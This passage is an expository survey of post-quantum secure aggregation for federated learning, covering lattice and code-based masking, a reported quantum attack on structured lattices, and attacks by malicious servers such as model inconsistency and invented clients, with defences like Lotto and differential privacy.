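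Cryptographers handle this with a stricter model, the quantum random oracle model. Lansiaux, whose protocol uses lattice-based proofs, acknowledges that its security argument covers only the classical model. One difficulty is rewinding. Classical arguments show that a prover knows a secret by running the prover, returning it to an earlier state and giving it a second question. Reading a quantum prover's first answer may disturb its state, so it may be impossible to restore the earlier one.

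This gap in the proofs doesn't give anyone a way to read a client's vector. The proofs may well carry over to a quantum random oracle, because the seeds that OPA and Willow clients hash are long and random, and cryptographers have techniques for reprogramming such an oracle at points an attacker cannot guess. Showing that they do requires a new argument for each protocol, which the choice of a lattice problem doesn't supply.

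### Replacing the vulnerable parts

Post-quantum standards already exist for two of the weak components. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to move from quantum-vulnerable algorithms to post-quantum signatures and key establishment. The main lattice-based standards are ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures.

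ML-KEM is a key encapsulation mechanism. The sender uses the recipient's public key to produce a random symmetric key and a ciphertext that contains it. The recipient recovers the key from the ciphertext, and symmetric encryption under that key protects the message. *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (Bitzer, Egger and colleagues, 2026) uses a mechanism of this type to send Shamir shares through the server to committee members. The same approach would suit FLDP and OPA, since neither needs a particular encryption scheme for its shares.

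The amount of data a client must send depends on the size of the committee. An ML-KEM ciphertext at the middle security level takes 1,088 bytes, so a client that encrypts shares for 50 OPA members would send about 54 kilobytes of ciphertexts. With Armadillo's 512 decryptors, the total would be about 557 kilobytes, more than three times a client's entire upload for a vector of 1,000 entries. A harder problem for Armadillo is that a decryptor that complains has to prove it decrypted a share correctly, so any replacement scheme would need an efficient proof of the same kind.

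Signatures are easier to replace, but compressing them without losing post-quantum security is harder. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou suggest aggregate signatures to reduce OPA's communication, but the best-known aggregate scheme, BLS, uses elliptic curves. Using BLS would bring back the vulnerability to quantum attacks that the lattice masks were meant to avoid.

Lattice-based proofs could replace Bulletproofs in Willow, but they are usually longer, which matters because every client's proof goes into the tree that the verifiers check. Bell-Clark and colleagues leave a detailed comparison of proof systems to future work.

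Both ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on Module-LWE. An FLDP deployment with ML-KEM channels would therefore depend on structured lattices for its privacy, even though its masks use plain LWE.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published one new quantum attack on structured lattices and three results that support the security of some lattice problems. An AI model found the attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its own statement the same day. Anthropic had shared the findings with several CIRG members two weeks earlier.

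According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack covers certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. It exploits power-of-two cyclotomic rings, which are the polynomial rings described earlier, where X to the power N becomes −1. Two numbers determine its running time. The degree n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, and the rank k is the number of polynomial components. Apart from polynomial factors, the attack takes

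n^(poly(k) · log n)

steps, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, this is n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial: it grows faster than any fixed power of n, but far more slowly than an exponential. A comparison of n^(log₂ n) with 2ⁿ shows the difference. At n = 16, both are 65,536. At n = 32, the first is about 34 million and the second about 4.3 billion. At n = 64, they are about 69 billion and 18 billion billion. (These numbers illustrate growth only and are not costs of the attack.)

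Cryptographers had expected the difficulty of structured lattice problems to grow exponentially with the degree, even for a quantum computer. Ryan explains that the most practical earlier attacks ignore the ring structure and treat a structured lattice like a generic one of the same size. The new attack shows that structured lattices are easier than generic ones at extremely large degrees.

The attack is infeasible at the sizes in use. CIRG reports that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and that older attacks still require much less computation. The new attack gains most as the degree grows, but these standards reach their higher security levels by raising the rank and keeping the degree at 256. CIRG nevertheless considers it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon. It recommends continuing the transition,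 choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organisations to speed up their transition. However, Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic itself had less "long-term confidence" in two major standards because of the algorithm.

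The quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson gave the harshest early reading. Before the paper was public, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that nobody could still consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers, and that the field would have to fall back on generic LWE. Once the paper appeared, he added a qualification, which Tsai reproduces: the attack's cost is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part. The published evidence better supports the qualified version. The attack removes a reason for long-term confidence in these rings but does not weaken any standard in use.

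Ring-LWE had already lost some theoretical support. Its best-known hardness proof, from 2012, shows that Ring-LWE is hard if certain problems on ideal lattices are hard. According to the cr.yp.to blog (June 2026), no expert would still rely on ideal lattices as a foundation. If those problems turn out to be easy, the proof no longer supports the hardness of Ring-LWE, but Ring-LWE could still be hard.

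Researchers have also proposed new attacks for ordinary computers. CIRG mentions slightly subexponential attacks that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, derives one for Ring-LWE with keys made of zeros and ones and errors spread evenly over a known range. The document, which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's prompting, describes itself as expository and not as a practical attack. The attack depends on a theorem from other preprints, and its constants are too large to say at what size it would overtake existing methods. However, the document's extensions also cover plain LWE, which has no ring structure.

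### Where this leaves Ring-LWE and plain LWE masks

Willow uses the kind of ring that the new quantum attack exploits, and its parameters differ from those CIRG assessed. The comparison is between Willow's setting for 1,000 clients with 100,000 entries and the ML-KEM version that Lansiaux uses.

| | ML-KEM | Willow's masks |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients per polynomial | 256 | 1,024 to 16,384 |
| Polynomials in the key | 3 | 1 |
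| Modulus | 3,329 (12 bits) | 91 bits |

Willow's security rests on a single polynomial of high degree, whereas ML-KEM uses several polynomials of low degree. The attack's speed-up grows with the degree, and the computation it needs rises steeply with the rank, which is the number of polynomials. This suggests that ML-KEM's margin does not automatically extend to Willow, but it is only an inference about the direction of the effect, not evidence that Willow's masks are weak. Ryan notes that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, so only a calculation for Willow's own parameters could establish its margin.

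No such assessment of Ring-LWE aggregation seems to have appeared by early December 2026. CIRG asks whether improvements will reduce the cost of breaking "other practical structured-lattice systems" but does not discuss secure aggregation. Bell-Clark and colleagues set Willow's parameters in 2024 with a public tool, the lattice estimator, and aimed for at least 128 bits of security against the attacks known at the time.

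FLDP, OPA and Armadillo are safer because their matrices have no ring structure for the quantum algorithm to exploit. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical foundation of these lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for the post-quantum security of mainstream unstructured systems.

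However, none of the three protocols uses plain LWE in its most conservative form. FLDP's errors are narrower than Regev's proof requires, and its parameters do not account for the information leaked by the sum of the keys. Armadillo's matrix is mostly zeros, and its published security estimates cover only attacks by ordinary computers. OPA's faster version relies on LWR, which inherits the hardness of LWE only if rounding discards enough of each number. With less rounding, LWR is trusted because no attacks on it are known.

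Aaronson asks why the standards use structured lattices at all, when larger keys would have avoided the risk. In secure aggregation, using plain LWE instead mainly adds computation, because clients can expand the public matrix from a short random string, and a masked vector has one entry per input entry with or without the structure. Phones may struggle with the extra computation for very large models, but it is practical for vectors of 100,000 entries, for which FLDP's measured client times were about a tenth of a second.

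### Lattice protocols without elliptic curves

Lansiaux's protocol, ZKFL-PQ, uses lattices for all three layers. Each hospital proves in zero knowledge that its update is below a length limit, encrypts the update with BFV, a Ring-LWE scheme that lets a server add ciphertexts, and sends everything through an ML-KEM channel. The test used a deliberately easy task, with five simulated clients and 1,000 synthetic records. One client sent seven huge random updates, starting in the fourth round. The server rejected them all, and accuracy stayed at 100%, compared with 23% without the check.

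A round took 2.91 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 0.149 seconds for unprotected training. Most of this overhead probably came from running ML-KEM in plain Python, because a version with ML-KEM alone took 2.38 seconds. The experiment encrypted only 512 of the model's 108,996 parameters, so the factor of 20 leaves out most of the encryption. Covering the whole model would take 213 times as many ciphertexts.

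The trust assumption is a bigger limitation. In the published algorithm, the server decrypts the sum. If it holds the decryption key, it can also decrypt each hospital's update, so even an honest-but-curious server would learn more than the total. The promised privacy therefore requires someone else to hold the key and decrypt only sums. Willow gives this role to a committee, while ZKFL-PQ would need a trusted decryptor.

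The protocol in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) has no single decryption key. Each client encrypts its update under its own Ring-LWE key, and the clients decrypt the sum together. Earlier protocols of this type had to add very large noise during decryption, which could double the amount of data. The new protocol needs only noise as wide as the ordinary encryption errors, because it tracks those errors and cancels them.

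The scheme stays secure even if the aggregator colludes with all clients but one, as long as everyone follows the protocol. It suits a stable group of hospitals or banks better than phones, which would have to repeat the setup in every round. Because it uses no proofs or commitments, it has no elliptic-curve cryptography for a quantum computer to break, but it also has no protection against a malicious server.

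### Codes in place of lattices

Bitzer and colleagues want an alternative in case lattice attacks improve, so they keep the structure of OPA and Willow but replace LWE with Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). LWE adds a small error to every equation, whereas LPN adds an error of any size to a few equations and leaves the rest exact. Anyone who knows the key can correct these errors with an error-correcting code.

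Accumulated errors are harder to handle with LPN than with LWE. Small LWE errors add up to a somewhat larger error, which a bigger modulus can accommodate. LPN errors fall in different places for different clients. If each of 50 clients has errors in 0.1% of its entries, nearly 5% of the entries in the sum are wrong, and the code has to correct all of them.

The leak from the key sum is also more damaging. Suppose two honest clients each have an error in 1% of their entries, and all numbers are modulo 2. The attacker learns the sum of their errors from the key sum. Where that sum is 0, either neither client has an error or both do, and the chance that both do is about 1 in 10,000. The attacker can therefore treat nearly all of those entries as exact.

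Bitzer and colleagues prove that the scheme stays secure if ordinary LPN is hard at this much lower error rate. They also give a matching attack, which shows that the loss actually occurs when all but two clients collude. By their formula, 128 bits of security at the rate in this example would require a key of about 870,000 entries. With lattices, the designer only has to double the width of the errors to account for the corresponding leak.

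Such long keys are worthwhile only for long vectors, where the relative overhead shrinks roughly with the cube root of the vector's length. The key sharing can run once for many rounds, but the same clients must then take part in every round, as in private stream aggregation. The protocol assumes an honest-but-curious server, and Bitzer and colleagues treat defences against a malicious one as a separate matter. If the shares are encrypted with HQC, a code-based scheme, no part of the protocol depends on lattices or elliptic curves.

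### Protection without computational assumptions

Information-theoretic schemes are secure against attackers with unlimited computing power, including those with quantum computers. They need random masks or shares as long as the input, because they cannot expand a short secret into a long mask. Bitzer and colleagues calculate that their code-based protocol needs less communication than one such scheme, SwiftAgg+, when a moderate or large number of clients may collude. The advantage grows with the length of the vectors.

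*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) presents a scheme of this kind for networks of small devices. Each device sends only the sign of each entry in its update. A local edge server learns the majority vote of its devices, hides it with a one-time pad (a random mask used only once), and passes it to a central cloud. The cloud learns only the combined result.

The protocol relies on trust assumptions instead of computational ones. The cloud must follow the protocol and must not collude with the edge servers. Fewer than half of an edge server's devices may pool their data with it. Each pair of edge servers also needs fresh random numbers for every round, delivered without the cloud seeing the exchange, for instance on tapes distributed in advance.

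Joo and colleagues point out that the guarantee becomes only computational if the edge servers expand short seeds or exchange the numbers over encrypted channels that the cloud can observe. By inference, if those channels used Diffie–Hellman keys, a cloud that had recorded the exchange could use a quantum computer to recover the pads.

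## What can a malicious server still learn in federated learning?

Even if an aggregation protocol ensures that a malicious server learns only a permitted sum, the server in federated learning also supplies the model from which each client computes its input, and it usually chooses which clients take part and how often. A proof about masks and participant lists does not limit these powers.

### Different models for different clients

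Security proofs treat the honest clients' inputs as fixed. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, pointed out that this assumption fails in federated learning, because a client's update depends on both its data and the model it receives. A malicious server can send different versions of the model to different clients in the same round, which they call model inconsistency.

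In the earlier example, three clients have inputs 4, 7 and 2. If the server sends the first and third clients models that make their updates zero whatever their data, the protocol adds 0, 7 and 0 and correctly returns 7, the second client's input. The incorruptible ideal party would return the same sum. The server can do this with any number of clients and without colluders.

Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated two attacks of this kind. The first isolates one client's entire update, so the server can apply the usual methods for reconstructing training data. The other clients could easily notice this attack because their own updates would be all zeros. The second isolates only a tiny part of the update and is harder to detect, since honest updates also contain many zeros. The researchers used it to test whether a particular image was in the target's training batch. On three collections of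 small images, the test was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images, and more than 96% accurate in the worst setting. It never missed an image that was present, but similar-looking images could cause false alarms.

One paper concluded that secure aggregation gives no additional protection against a malicious server in federated learning. This holds for the 2017 and 2020 protocols it examined, but not for Flamingo, OPA or TAPAS, which tie the masks to the model. FLDP lacks this safeguard because its public matrix does not depend on the model.

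### One altered model for everyone

Checking that all clients have the same model does not help if that model is malicious. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) studies a server that changes the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) as well as its weights. The altered model keeps traces of different clients' data separate even after secure aggregation adds their updates together.

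In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, 100 clients each trained on 64 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures. From the total of a single round, the server recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images and could tell which client each came from. The strongest earlier method recovered 50. On two other image collections, the server recovered 77% and 81% of the images. The researchers counted an image as recovered if its similarity to the original passed a threshold, so not every reconstruction was exact.

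In this experiment, the server sent each client a different version of the model, which a consistency check would have exposed. Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack with the same model for all clients. The server recovered only slightly fewer images, but it could no longer link them to individual clients, and the attack needed a larger model.

### What clients can check

Clients can compare models by exchanging signatures, as some protocols do for participant lists. This adds a round of communication. Tying the masks to the model avoids the extra round. A survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), recommends verifying that clients hold the same model.

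Additional servers can do some of the work of checking that clients received the same model. In *RLSA-PFL*, Sultan, Bo and colleagues (2025) have intermediate servers compare authentication codes for the models that clients received. The servers can detect an inconsistency as long as at least one of them and two clients are honest. In Mario, by Nguyen and colleagues, a leading server sends out the model and the other servers each send a short hash of it. Suppose that two of five servers may be corrupt. A client then requires two matching hashes. If the leader is corrupt, at most one other server is, so at least one matching hash comes from an honest server. That server has confirmed that this is the model the servers agreed on, which a comparison between clients can't do.

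Without such a server, clients have to judge the model themselves. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because phones have limited computing power and the server can disguise the changes within ordinary layers. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) discusses two ways to check the model. Cryptographic proofs that the model follows from the clients' earlier updates give strong assurance but require a lot of computation. Searching the model for suspicious weights or layers takes little computation, but it does not work if clients receive only part of the model.

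Some forms of training also need clients to have different models. In asynchronous training, for example, slower clients may still be working on an older version. Pasquini and colleagues consider it an open problem to prevent model inconsistency efficiently in that setting.

### A minimum number of contributors for each entry

Suimon and colleagues propose a defence that does not require clients to inspect the model. A protocol may require a minimum number of clients in a sum, but this minimum applies to the whole update, which can have millions of entries, and some of those entries may have only one contributor. Suppose three clients send (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 5). The total is (7, 5), and its second entry is the third client's value. Many reconstruction attacks depend on creating such entries. If the server could see only entries with at least two contributors, it would learn the 7 but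 not the 5.

The protocol extends Flamingo. Each client adds extra masks at the positions where its update is nonzero, lists those positions, and shares the masks with Flamingo's decryptors. The decryptors count the contributors at each position and return the masks only where there are enough. If the server inflates the count at a position by naming clients that contributed nothing there, the returned masks do not match those in the total, so the entry stays hidden.

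Colluding clients could also inflate the count, so the decryptors have to raise the threshold by the largest number of colluders they expect. If up to 25 of 256 clients may collude, the decryptors would need 27 contributors at a position to guarantee that at least two are honest.

The decryptors' replies grow with the number of protected entries, so the committee loses some of the advantage of handling only short keys. Suimon and colleagues reduce this burden by protecting only selected layers, which make up 5% to 40% of the update, depending on the model. They judge the remaining overhead acceptable.

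The protocol also reveals to the server and the decryptors which positions each client changed. Suimon and colleagues acknowledge that a server could infer properties of a client's data from these positions, as in the second attack by Pasquini and colleagues, and claim only that the protocol prevents reconstruction.

### Asking the same clients again

A server can also compare totals from different rounds. In ordinary training, subtracting one total from another does not exactly isolate a client's input, because inputs change with the model and the training batches.

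Pasquini and colleagues describe earlier work by Lam and colleagues, who separated individual updates over many rounds. The server kept the model fixed and had additional information about who took part, while clients trained on the same data every round. Pasquini and colleagues note that these conditions do not fit large deployments in which a phone probably takes part only once. They are more realistic for a small group of hospitals that join every round.

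Zhao and colleagues say that careful client selection can prevent such leaks by ensuring that no update can be singled out. Gilbert describes a strategy by So and colleagues for doing this, but it assumes an honest-but-curious server. A malicious server that controls the selection could ignore the strategy.

### Can the server play every other client?

Gilbert's thesis also makes a much more general claim, stated as a lemma, that secure aggregation cannot be secure against a malicious server without a trusted third party.

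In the proof, the server plays every client except one, runs their side of the protocol correctly, and subtracts its invented inputs from the total. If the protocol returns an average instead, let x₁ be the honest client's input, x₂ the server's invented one, and y the average of the two. The server then calculates

x₁ = 2y − x₂.

Stronger encryption would not help, because the server is entitled to y and chose x₂ itself.

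The argument is sound, but it depends on clients having no verified identities. Without them, the honest client cannot tell other phones from programs running on the server. Gilbert rules out a trusted PKI because its operator might collude with the server, take a bribe or be impersonated. This concern has some basis. Gilbert recalls that a compromised certificate authority once issued a fraudulent certificate for Google to the Iranian government, which used it to spy on traffic.

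The proof fails if there is a trustworthy PKI, because the honest client can encrypt its key shares to registered clients and accept only messages they have signed. The server cannot impersonate a client whose secret key it does not have. The lemma therefore shows that clients need some outside source of identity. It does not refute the malicious-server version of the 2017 protocol, which already assumes a PKI.

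However, a PKI proves only that a message came from the holder of a registered key, not that each key belongs to a different person. Gilbert also describes a server that registers many fake clients. Pasquini and colleagues, by contrast, consider a PKI enough to rule out simple attacks with invented clients. Whether a PKI prevents such attacks depends on who controls registration and what evidence of identity they require. Willow does not require a PKI for ordinary clients, and its designers accept that the server can therefore invent them.

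Gilbert also objects that a third party trusted to run the setup and select the clients could simply give each client its mask. But a PKI requires less trust. A party that handed out the masks could help the server read every update, whereas a PKI's operator never learns them and does not have to deal with dropouts in every round. The third party also does not have to choose who takes part.

### Letting clients select themselves

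A server that chooses the participants may not need to create fake ones. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 registered clients collude with it. If each round has a few hundred places, the server can fill almost all of them from its 1,000 colluders, so the round lacks an honest majority even though 99% of registered clients are honest.

*Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lets clients determine by lot whether they take part. Each client has a secret key for a verifiable random function, which turns the round number into a random-looking number and a proof that the client calculated it correctly. A client may join only if its number falls below a public limit. Each key gives exactly one valid number per round, so a colluder that was not selected cannot produce a lower one. The participants check one another's proofs and sign the list of participants, so the server cannot give them different lists.

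The server still has some influence over which clients take part. Lotto invites about 30% more clients than it needs, to ensure it has enough, and the server removes the surplus. If the server removes only honest clients, the expected share of colluders rises by a factor of up to about 1.3. The server could also understate the population size to raise the limit and admit more colluders, so clients refuse to continue if the announced population is too small.

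Jiang and colleagues give an example with 200,000 clients, of whom 1,000 collude and 200 take part in each round. If the server chose the participants freely, it could easily give colluders more than 5% of the places. With Lotto, the probability that colluders get more than 5% is about 1.3 in 10 million. In their experiments, Lotto lengthened training rounds by less than 10%.

The scheme keeps the colluders' share of a round close to their share of the population, so if the server had registered half of all clients, about half the participants would be its own. Jiang and colleagues therefore rely on mass registration being expensive. They mention a Hong Kong certificate that requires a personal identity document, which would be a lot to ask of an ordinary phone app's users. Their PKI must also be trusted more than one that only records public keys, because it generates the secret keys that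 determine who is selected.

### What differential privacy can bound

Differential privacy can limit what the server learns even if it sends clients an altered model. If an honest client clips its update and adds noise, the bound on what the update reveals about its data holds whatever model the client received. This protection fails if the server is responsible for adding the noise, since a malicious server can leave it out.

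If the clients divide the noise among themselves, as in FLDP, inventing clients reduces the noise that protects a real client's update, but model inconsistency does not. Suppose that each of 100 clients should add a hundredth of the required noise variance. If all of them are honest and the server sends 99 of them models that make their updates zero, they still add their noise, and the total contains the full amount. If the server instead invents 99 of the clients, only the one real client's share remains.

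The first case is still harmful because any trace of sensitive data in the total can have come only from the target, whereas normally it could have come from any of the 100 clients. Pasquini and colleagues make this criticism of schemes that combine secure aggregation with differential privacy, and they name the one by Stevens and colleagues. Enough noise can still hide the target's data in these schemes, but the server can attribute anything that leaks to the target.

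Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of missing noise with 700 clients, 70 of whom took part in each of 50 rounds. When 40% of the participants added no noise, the privacy budget rose from the planned ε = 6 to 11.8. The factor e^ε limits how well anyone can test whether a particular client's data were used. If a test wrongly flags 0.1% of clients whose data were not used, with a budget of 6 it can correctly flag at most about 40% of clients whose data were used. At 11.8, the calculated limit is far above 100%, so the budget guarantees nothing at that error rate.

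A server that chooses the participants can remove almost all the noise. In another example, Jiang and colleagues calculate a total ε of 265 when the server chooses, compared with 1.8 under Lotto. Each round also uses up some of the privacy budget, so a client selected repeatedly needs more noise each time for the same overall protection.

Noise can make the model less accurate, but having many honest clients reduces this effect. Zhao and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 5 in a single client's update prevented all image recovery, but would also have ruined training. They point out that 10,000 clients each adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would produce the same total noise. The server divides the total by the number of clients, so the noise in the average update would have a standard deviation of only 0.0005. The image-recovery test measured whether images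 were recognisable, so it does not provide a formal privacy bound.

Gilbert proposes relying on noise alone, without secure aggregation, so that clients need not trust the server's account of who takes part. In one test, adding uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to every weight stopped a well-known reconstruction method, and averaging over 100 clients would reduce such noise tenfold. But the test covered a known attack on an ordinary model, so it does not show that the same amount of noise would protect clients against a model designed to leak their data.

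### What post-quantum masks change

Post-quantum masks protect recorded updates for longer, provided that the encryption of the key shares is also post-quantum, but they do not prevent any of the leaks described above. The protocol deliberately gives the server a sum, and the server can extract the information from it immediately, with an ordinary computer and without breaking a mask. Model inconsistency, altered architectures and invented clients therefore remain as effective when LWE masks replace pairwise masks.

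Some of the defences bring back cryptography that a quantum computer could break. Suimon and colleagues derive their extra masks from Diffie–Hellman keys. This suggests that a server that stored a round's messages could later use a quantum computer to recompute these masks and read the entries the decryptors had withheld. Tying an LWE matrix to the model avoids this weakness because it needs only a hash function, which Shor's algorithm does not break.

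Lotto uses elliptic curves for both its random selection and its signatures. An attacker who had a quantum computer during a round could forge both and fill the round with colluders.
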